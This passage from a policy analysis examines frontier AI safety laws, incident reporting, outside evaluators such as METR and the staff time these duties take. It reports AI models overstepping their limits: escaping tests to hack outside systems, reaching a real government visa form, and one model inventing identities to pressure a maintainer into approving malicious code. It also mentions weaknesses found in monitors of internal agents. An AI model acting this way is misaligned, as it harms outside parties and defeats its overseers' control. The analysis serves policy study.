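Incident reporting is the item most likely to grow, since nobody knows in advance how many incidents there will be. The summaries are easier to control because a company can propose a schedule that matches its existing reviews. Anthropic, for example, could then reuse parts of its risk reports. But because SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", a company that assesses less has less to summarise. BIS's draft has the same weakness. SB 53 partly guards against this by making the company's own framework binding.

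Fining companies for breaking their commitments could lead them to make fewer or vaguer ones, but the fine is too small to give them much reason to avoid making commitments or to keep the ones they make. If a company's lawyers thought there was a 10% chance of breaking a particular promise, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The lawyers probably worry more about embarrassment and lawsuits.

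Duties that several jurisdictions share take less work to meet than four separate laws would suggest. In July 2026, two law firms disagreed about how closely the three state laws align. Davis Wright Tremaine called them "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described an emerging patchwork. For frameworks and model reports, Davis Wright Tremaine's description is closer. A company can write one framework detailed enough for New York and publish it everywhere. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that the companies' existing frameworks already matched much of the EU Code.

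Incident deadlines differ more, but mainly in form. A company that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, though it has to write the report when it knows less and may need to correct it later. The Illinois audit and the EU's wider definition of an incident are differences of substance. The EU definition covers events that companies don't have to report to any state.

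New York also dropped the whistleblower protection that was in an earlier version of the RAISE Act. CSIS calls such protection highly effective and cheap, and considers its removal a missed opportunity. The removal must save companies very little, since any company that complies with SB 53 has already set up the reporting channel.

### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders can read the frameworks and model reports that companies have published under the law. Companies and members of the public submit incident reports through a Cal OES website, but the law exempts those reports and the summaries on internal use from California's public records act. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor will see the contents, possibly after companies have removed what they regard as trade secrets. Cal OES will start publishing summary reports in 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how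 many incident reports companies have filed.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security evaluation without enough safeguards, and its models broke out of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people assumed California's law was for this kind of event, but the state said it did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In California, a break-in by a model counts only if somebody is hurt, the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived its own developer, and the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

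There is a good reason for that exclusion, since developers deliberately push their models into misbehaving and reporting each instance would overwhelm the state with ordinary test results. But a model that attacks another company's computers is acting outside the test. A definition based on whether the model's actions reached outside systems would have covered the Hugging Face attack and still excluded the routine results.

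Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. Wiener also wrote SB 53, a narrower law, and told Pho that choosing it had been a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 too, asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026. A company in that position wants to look responsible after an accident, and a stricter law also binds its competitors. Still, a regulated company seldom asks for more paperwork if the existing amount is a severe burden.

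California acted on the hack, but not because of a report under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

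Publicity about one serious incident helped to uncover others, which was part of what the law was supposed to do. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack became known, other developers looked for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the consequences. A new White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.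 Federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents the next day. A harmless mistake thus changed federal policy within weeks, though it would be hard to argue that it met California's definition of a reportable incident.

The European Union has had trouble with its wider definition of an incident. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI suggests in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. It wants a broader reading of the Act and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

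So far, AI incidents have been under-reported, whereas FDA officials found over-reporting in drug trials. An AI company can often argue that it had no duty to report, and reporting might bring an investigation. If legislators widen the definition of a reportable incident and raise the penalties at the same time, AI companies could easily start over-reporting too.

### Detail and triage

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it produces evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks the claims.

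On this view, the value of a disclosure depends on whether an official can check it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify three decisions that California has to make early and that they expect to shape how it manages risk for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort urgent reports from the rest. They also want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

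Up to a point, a more detailed framework is easier for an official to check. A company can hardly break a statement like "We test our models for biological risk before release", but if its framework names the tests and the score at which it adds safeguards, the attorney general can compare those commitments with what happened. A detailed framework also goes out of date faster and, like Anthropic's three-month testing schedule, can get in the way of better work. A company that has to publish and justify every change might keep a bad test to avoid the trouble of replacing it. New York's experience will show whether more detail helps, since large developers there have to provide it from January.

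Triage matters more as definitions of a reportable incident widen. Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off on its contractors' platforms for 11 months. If a law had required a report taking 32 hours to prepare for each of the 1,197 flagged conversations, nearly all of them tests, the company would have spent about 38,000 hours, or a year's work for 19 people. A single report on the filter failure would have given the state nearly all the information it needed. Legislators can require this kind of report by defining the incident as the failure of a safeguard and letting the company attach a list of individual cases.

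The state also needs people with the expertise to judge which reports matter, because the alarming reports aren't always the important ones. A model submitting visa forms sounds comical, but it shows that a model under test could reach a live government website and that nobody noticed for three months. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Cal OES, which suggests that the office is hiring such people. Another of the report's writers has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

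LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the three state laws require a company to report an incident but don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. Without logs, officials can't check whether the company's account is accurate. Keeping logs takes little staff time, so requiring them would raise the assurance value of a report while taking hardly any time from safety work. However, the logs would contain sensitive data that someone has to protect.

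### Too little or too much

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the laws require too little. The group, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own statement that the bill "does a little, not enough". The first year largely supports the objection about enforcement, because the state's main action against a frontier developer followed a public scandal.

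Matias and Zhang object to the laws' coverage. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No frontier developer has to be involved in such an attack, so better reports from OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't reveal it. California's legislators had already accepted, in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may need another law.

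Other critics object to the burden of compliance. Rinehart argues that the RAISE Act tried to handle transparency, employee protection, technical safety and liability at once, and so risked putting compliance ahead of safety. Rinehart also asks why a developer should have to prove that releasing a model was reasonable if an independent audit has already certified the model as safe. That was a good question about the June 2025 bill, but New York has since removed the audit. Rinehart's argument about biological weapons holds up better. Building one takes materials as well as information, so controlling the materials might prevent more harm than controlling the model.

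The frontier laws apply to a handful of the richest companies in the world and mostly require documents those companies already write. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, defended it by saying it "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies were doing. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer attack state AI laws in general, including Colorado's, as costly regulations that will derail American AI. That complaint fits the frontier laws poorly, whatever its merits for laws that reach thousands of businesses.

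Bores's defence also limits what supporters can claim for the laws. If companies barely have to change anything, the laws impose little burden but ordinarily add little safety. Their benefit comes when a company is tempted to abandon its safety plan, which is the situation Bores said the act was for. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law didn't prevent this because it requires a developer to keep the promises in its current framework but allows it to rewrite that framework.

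John Bailey, also at AEI, is more favorable than Rinehart. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. AEI seldom defends regulation, so his support is some evidence that the burden is tolerable. CSIS finds a similar preference in state legislatures, where the heaviest bills failed and the modest ones became law. This shows which rules can pass, but they may be weaker than what is needed.

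The argument that these laws are burdensome is stronger for the future than for the present. A developer that has one serious incident in 2027 may have to report it to California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office, and through the White House's new process, each with its own definition and deadline. The Trump administration has pressed for a federal law that would override state laws, and a single form would save some of this work. But the state requirements overlap so much that the saving would be modest, and a company could lose far more time to one badly drafted federal definition than to four decent ones.

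California is already moving towards heavier duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends that companies report more kinds of incident and that the state set the baseline standards itself, with independent testing throughout a model's development. The state has published no estimate of the hours these proposals would take. The present laws take little work to comply with, largely because each company decides what its framework contains. If the state writes the standards, developers may have to run tests they would not have chosen, and how much safety work this displaces will depend on how well the state chooses the tests.

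## Outside evaluators and the 2026 proposals for mandatory review

In November 2026, California's officials recommended independent testing. Some developers already let outside evaluators test their models or review their safety claims. The evaluator does most of the work, so a review seems to take little time from the developer's safety team. But evaluators are safety researchers too, and there are few of them, so a review may displace safety work elsewhere.

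The best evidence comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic several times with different amounts of access. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

### What each side has to supply

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators must know how to assess frontier models and how such tests can go wrong, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company. The developer has to supply information and people who can explain it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR thought this came much closer to rigorous outside scrutiny, but admitted that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

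In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

The only published staffing figure is for METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or about 1,100 hours of METR's time at 40 hours a week. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

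Anthropic's side probably took much less time. If each interview took an employee two hours, the interviews took 30 hours. Even if collecting the data and vetting the draft took ten times as long, the total would be 330 hours, less than a tenth of what the August Risk Report would have taken at the 20 hours a page assumed earlier. But few people can do this work, because whoever decides what to redact has to understand both the research and what a rival could learn from it, which a lawyer can't do alone.

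Evaluators may also need time with a model before its release. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models for this assessment, so it caused no delay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, had a one-month assessment window. A developer that delayed a release by a month for evaluators' testing would lose sales, but its safety staff would lose little time.

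### What deeper access bought

| METR's review | What METR could see | Published effort | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The February Risk Report and some non-public material | None given | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the August Risk Report | Three authors, "relatively lightweight" | Risk probably low, but the report was far from ruling out misalignment |
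| November 2026, on automated research | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews | 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

With modest access, METR (2026) found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence in its May review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR judged the survey too small and its questions too coarse to support much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. METR updated its review to account for Anthropic's planned corrections and dropped its objection to how the company had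 presented the evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and they gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They doubted that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

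The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the 11-week assessment. In the public report, Anthropic had put the speedup from AI in its research at less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the actual speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Rounding this to "about two" would have given the public a better idea of the speedup than "less than two" did.

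METR could have found that discrepancy by comparing the public and private reports, as Jurkovic and colleagues did with the misalignment section. The 11 weeks of extra work mainly produced an independent estimate. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

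That estimate is still very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and its team did not all agree. The benchmark data gave 1.9 times, or between 1.1 and 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Research overall would speed up by less than that, because researchers still have to wait for training runs.

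All three reviews concluded that the risk was low, but the deeper review also showed that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. That finding matters if the company or a government acts on it. Reading the internal report takes little effort and seems to catch a good share of the problems, so it makes sense as the default, with 11-week assessments for questions that documents can't answer.

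### What turned up during preparation

Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had given it access.

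Anthropic had found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

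Assembling records for METR exposed a gap in Anthropic's search before METR had read anything, so the work was not pure overhead. Karnofsky had described a similar benefit from writing the Safeguards Report. Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts later anyway, but it widened its search only after this discovery. The company also signed an agreement with METR for a separate investigation of the incidents. METR's home page, which features work up to November 2026, shows an investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face but no findings on these four incidents.

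More outside testing can also create hazards. One outside partner built all the tests in which the four incidents occurred, and the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Bot Mutiny also reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Each new evaluator needs a correctly configured test environment, and an evaluator in a hurry is more likely to misconfigure it.

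Other outside work is substantive safety work that reduces risk directly. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

### Findings that outsiders can't check

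The public saw less of the evidence behind the November assessment than METR did. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. If faster progress at other labs is dangerous, that is a reasonable safety argument as well as a commercial one.

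Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the assessment, in which METR would have examined how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. The result would have shown whether resources freed from one kind of work go to safety, which is the quantity *k* in the model of crowding out. METR had not reached any conclusion when the check ended.

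Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

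METR takes no payment from Anthropic but does accept free use of its models. It disclosed that one person on the November assessment had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help readers judge its work, but they also confirm that Gyges has a point.

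The terms have improved since the October review. Anthropic can't veto its embedded METR team's findings, and it can require redactions only within categories set in advance, although it decides what falls into them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss.

Cotra (2026) works at METR but makes a different criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety practices that work, scientists outside the industry could judge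 the evidence, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

If Cotra is right, evaluators' time is less valuable when spent checking a company's document than when spent investigating. The May review is partly a counterexample, since checking the document turned up a miscount and a weak survey. But the miscount was a small error, and METR's own tests did more to establish how dangerous the model was.

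### Did evaluation draw people away from other safety research?

Karnofsky worried about the time of safety staff inside one company, while readers of his post argued about resources across the whole field. One critic, who had wanted safety advocates to press governments for a slowdown, objected that most of the field's resources had instead gone into plans built on if-then commitments. Under these plans, evaluators such as METR and Apollo would develop the tests, and people inside companies and governments would develop the commitments that the tests triggered. The critic guessed that such plans had drawn about 60% of talent and funding.

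A METR employee who tracks its hiring replied that METR had not used up much experienced talent, since only two or three of its current staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. A reply listed 14 staff who had been around the field for four to eight years and would probably be doing related work if METR didn't exist. The employee went through most of the names, noting that one had come straight from an undergraduate degree, another had come partway through a doctorate, and others had worked on policy or grants. The employee conceded that an earlier wording had overstated the case, but still denied that METR had done much harm to the supply of talent.

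The two sides counted different things. Crowding out depends on what people would otherwise have done, and their previous jobs are only a clue to that. Someone who joins METR from university has not left a safety job, but might otherwise have taken one elsewhere. The reply addressed the better question, but its only evidence was a reader's impression.

The 60% is also only an impression. It includes people who worked on company policies as well as evaluators, and it leaves out safety researchers at the AI companies. Assuming half the field works at those companies, the share falls to 30%. Another commenter thought the critic had overlooked a lot of research on reducing misalignment, and said that METR and Apollo had moved away from this strategy at least a year earlier. No organisation seems to have published what its evaluators gave up to join, information that would settle the matter.

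The headcount is only part of the critic's argument. Tests designed to trigger a pause lose some of their value if nobody will pause, and Anthropic had just dropped its commitment to do so. The METR employee described a different purpose, which is to maintain an independent body of experts that can tell the world how dangerous current AI systems are. Tests can serve that purpose even if no company has promised to act on the results.

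### The 2026 proposals

Companies can withdraw from the present arrangements, and several proposals would make that harder. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every frontier company to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

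In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would take no staff time, and safety staff might use it to catch up. METR's November assessment took 78 days, so one like it would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Evaluators who already work at the company could start sooner, which is a good argument for having them there.

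Before that, in October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on the Frontier Act, the rival federal bill, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. By his account, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

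The Next Web reported in October that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of METR's three reviews would meet that test. They found that the risk was low but that the evidence for this was inadequate. Such a finding should lead a company to do more work, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent. A law could give these findings some force without a ban by requiring developers to fix the weaknesses that evaluators identify.

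The table shows the estimated staff time one company would spend on the main elements in a year. The estimates assume a 40-hour week, 48 working weeks a year, 330 hours of the developer's time per deep review (as estimated above), and two hours a week of an employee's time for each embedded evaluator.

| Requirement | Evaluators needed | Developer's staff time |
|---|---|---|
| A review as deep as METR's November assessment on each of three risks, twice a year | 3.4 | 1,980 hours, about one person |
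| Six embedded evaluators | 6 | 576 hours, under a third of a person |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | None | None, though the company loses time |

One extra person is a trivial cost for a frontier developer, unless nobody else can answer the evaluators' questions. But a smaller company would pay nearly as much, so the burden would be greater for a new entrant. This lends some support to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that ask for them. Limiting the duties to companies above a revenue threshold, as the state laws do, would address most of that objection.

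### Whether enough evaluators exist

Evaluators are in shorter supply than the developer's money. If the 14 people named in the comments are about half of METR's staff, as the reply implied, METR had about 28 employees in early 2026. Giving the four companies in its pilot three deep reviews twice a year would take about 14 evaluators, or half its staff. Embedding six people at each company would take 24, or nearly all of its staff. METR may have hired since then, but it could hardly do both and still develop new tests.

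Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. A large consultancy can supply more people than METR, but Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. A model can perform much better with better surrounding software, so evaluators have to test the whole agent, which is still expensive. If a law requires more reviews than experts can do, companies will find somebody to sign them off, as the Nimrod project team did with QinetiQ.

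Letting anyone evaluate without a licence would quickly increase the number of evaluators, but would also let a company choose a friendly reviewer. Licensing would guard against that, but would take up some of the evaluators' time. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their evidence so that others can judge their competence, though this doesn't work well when the developer redacts most of it.

METR staff have previously argued that companies' reluctance to share access held them back more than a shortage of staff did, especially on light tasks such as reviewing a policy. That may have been true when companies gave little access. Anthropic's embedded team has removed much of that obstacle at one company, and if a law removed it everywhere, a shortage of staff would become the main limit.

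EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, but it can't quickly increase the number of people who know how a model might fake good behaviour in a test. A METR employee said most of its staff had not been doing full-time technical safety work before they joined. If so, evaluators can train newcomers, and the field could expand without taking everyone from safety research. The experienced people who train them would still have less time for evaluations.

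## How to size documentation and evaluation duties for frontier AI

A law that required a deep review of every model would use evaluators' and safety researchers' scarce time on models that pose little danger. Whoever drafts a duty, whether a legislator, a regulator or a developer writing its own policy, has to decide how much of that time it should take. One way is to name the decision the duty informs, estimate how many hours the duty would take, and estimate how often it would change the decision. The drafter can then set who must comply, how often and in what depth.

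### From a decision to a number of hours

A test for dangerous capabilities helps an executive decide whether to release a model, and an incident report helps other developers decide where to look in their own systems. Some duties fail at this first step, such as the volume checks on frozen tubes in pathogen laboratories, which couldn't help anybody decide whether to investigate a theft.

Estimates of the burden of documentation and evaluation duties should count the hours they take from safety staff whose work nobody else can do. Lawyers' hours and money should be counted separately, because a company can get more of both. BIS's estimate for its reporting rule didn't separate safety staff hours from the rest.

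An extra hour of compliance does harm when it lowers risk less than the safety work it displaces, and there is a rough way to check this without drawing any curves. If a duty takes h scarce hours and has a chance q of changing a decision, the company spends h/q hours for each decision changed. Let T be the hours of ordinary safety testing it takes to find one problem serious enough to change the same kind of decision. The duty is worth its hours if

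h/q < T.

If the decisions it changes matter v times as much as those that testing changes, q becomes qv. The comparison doesn't require a monetary value for a catastrophe, because both sides are measured in hours.

Past experience gives a starting value for q. For instance, FDA officials found 14% of their sample of drug safety reports informative. But ten reports that changed nothing are only weak evidence that the eleventh will be useless, because even if each report had a 26% chance of changing something, all ten would change nothing about 5% of the time.

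### An invented developer under three designs

Suppose a developer has 40 safety staff who each work 1,920 hours a year, for a total of 76,800 hours. Only ten of them can run and interpret its tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer releases eight models a year, of which two are much more capable than their predecessors and six are cheaper or faster versions of existing models. These figures are invented, as are the hours and probabilities that follow.

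A legislator is considering three designs:

- **Full reports.** The developer writes a full report on every model, which takes 1,500 hours of safety staff time and 500 hours from lawyers and editors.
- **Periodic reports.** It writes two company-wide reports a year at 2,000 hours each, a 400-hour update for each of the two stronger models, and a 40-hour note for each minor version explaining why the last report still applies.
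- **Sampled checks.** It keeps its ordinary test records and writes a 400-hour yearly statement. Four times a year an outside evaluator picks 60 records at random, and safety staff spend three hours on each, finding the raw data and explaining it.

The ten specialists do half of the safety staff's hours under every design.

| Design | Safety staff hours a year | Share of all safety staff time | Share of the specialists' time |
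|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 12,000 | 16% | 31% |
| Periodic reports | 5,040 | 7% | 13% |
| Sampled checks | 1,120 | 1.5% | 3% |

Full reports would require 4,000 more hours from lawyers and editors, which the company can cover by hiring two people. The reports would also take up nearly a third of its specialists' time, and the company can't easily replace that.

If the developer's ordinary testing found one problem serious enough to delay a release in every 20,000 hours, each duty would have to uncover such problems at a higher rate per hour.

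| Duty | Hours each time | Chance of changing a decision | Hours per decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report on a much stronger model | 1,500 | 10% | 15,000 |
| Full report on a minor version | 1,500 | 1% | 150,000 |
| Company-wide periodic report | 2,000 | 15% | 13,000 |
| Update on a much stronger model | 400 | 8% | 5,000 |
| Short note on a minor version | 40 | 0.5% | 8,000 |
| Round of 60 sampled checks | 180 | 5% | 3,600 |

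Only the full reports on minor versions fail the comparison with testing, but they take 9,000 of the 12,000 hours. Using those hours for testing would uncover a serious problem about once every two years, whereas the reports would change a decision about once every 17 years.

A duty that passes the test on its own may still not be worth adding to others that overlap with it. Replacing the 400-hour update on a stronger model with a full report takes 1,100 more hours and raises the chance of changing a decision from 8% to 10%. That is 55,000 hours per extra decision changed, so the update is the better choice. Periodic reports and sampled checks overlap less, because the reports are meant to find risks the company has missed and the checks are meant to verify its records. Requiring both, without the yearly statement, would take 5,760 hours, or 7.5% of safety staff time.

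These results depend on the estimated hours. If the work takes three times as long as estimated, full reports would take 94% of the specialists' time, and the company-wide report would take 40,000 hours per decision changed and fail the test. The legislator should then try to shorten the report before dropping it. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by keeping time records through one reporting cycle. None seems to have published such records.

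### Who, how often and how deep

Much of the work in a safety report is the same whatever the size of the company. A smaller developer with eight safety staff and the same release schedule would spend a third of their time on periodic reports, compared with 7% at the larger developer. Sampled checks would take the smaller developer's staff 7% of their time. Requiring sampled checks instead of periodic reports from smaller developers is therefore a middle course between full duties and exemption.

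Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of a frontier developer would impose unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models, while a narrow one could miss a dangerous model. Thresholds based on training compute also become outdated. In the podcast interview *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a model that spends longer reasoning about each answer can match one trained with more compute, so models below a fixed threshold become steadily more capable. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI would be less likely to become outdated.

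The right reporting interval depends on how fast things change. If a fault appears at a random moment, the next report is on average half an interval away, so moving from half-yearly to quarterly reports catches it about six weeks sooner but doubles the hours spent on reporting. Requiring updates after a material change can usually catch faults as quickly with less work, if the rule defines the change in advance. Anthropic's old policy, for example, used a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

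*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar mix for outside auditors: occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. It also recommends that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one stops being true. That is a good rule for internal reports too, since the developer can then see which parts need rewriting.

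Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for the depth of an audit. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues wanted the lowest level, which they considered the best of current practice in January 2026, for frontier AI generally, and the second level soon for the leading companies. The top two weren't yet feasible. In its 11-week assessment of Anthropic, METR used internal data and staff interviews and had much of the access the proposal calls for at the second level, though for only one kind of risk. A regulator that required the top levels now would get reports with more certainty than anyone can justify. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise.

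### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction p of a developer's records is faulty. A record picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, so n independent picks are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of records that are faulty | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
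| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.006% | About 3 million |

For small p, the number of checks needed is about 3/p and hardly depends on the number of records, so 60 checks are about as informative for a company with a million records as for one with 5,000. Sampling is therefore a small burden for large developers, and the experiments on trial monitoring give some support for using it to find common faults.

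The formula assumes that the checker recognises a faulty record. If the checker does so only with probability d, the chance per check falls from p to dp. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a deficiency 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three. The paper concludes that better detection and better-aimed inspections are worth more than extra auditors, because automated checks can raise d at almost no cost. But the 69% assumes that the three audits are independent, and an auditor who misses a fault because they don't understand the control will probably miss it again.

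Random sampling is nearly useless for finding the faults that matter most. The four incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems involved seven runs among roughly 481 million transcripts. A reviewer reading at random would have had to read about 167 million transcripts, more than a third of the total, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the seven.

For such faults it is better to test the safeguard itself every time. ADAMON's lighter monitoring scheme made a similar exception for consent forms. A script that sent a forbidden question through every platform each day would probably have exposed Anthropic's 11-month filter gap within a day, but only if someone had remembered to include the contractors' platforms.

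### When the threat of an audit deters

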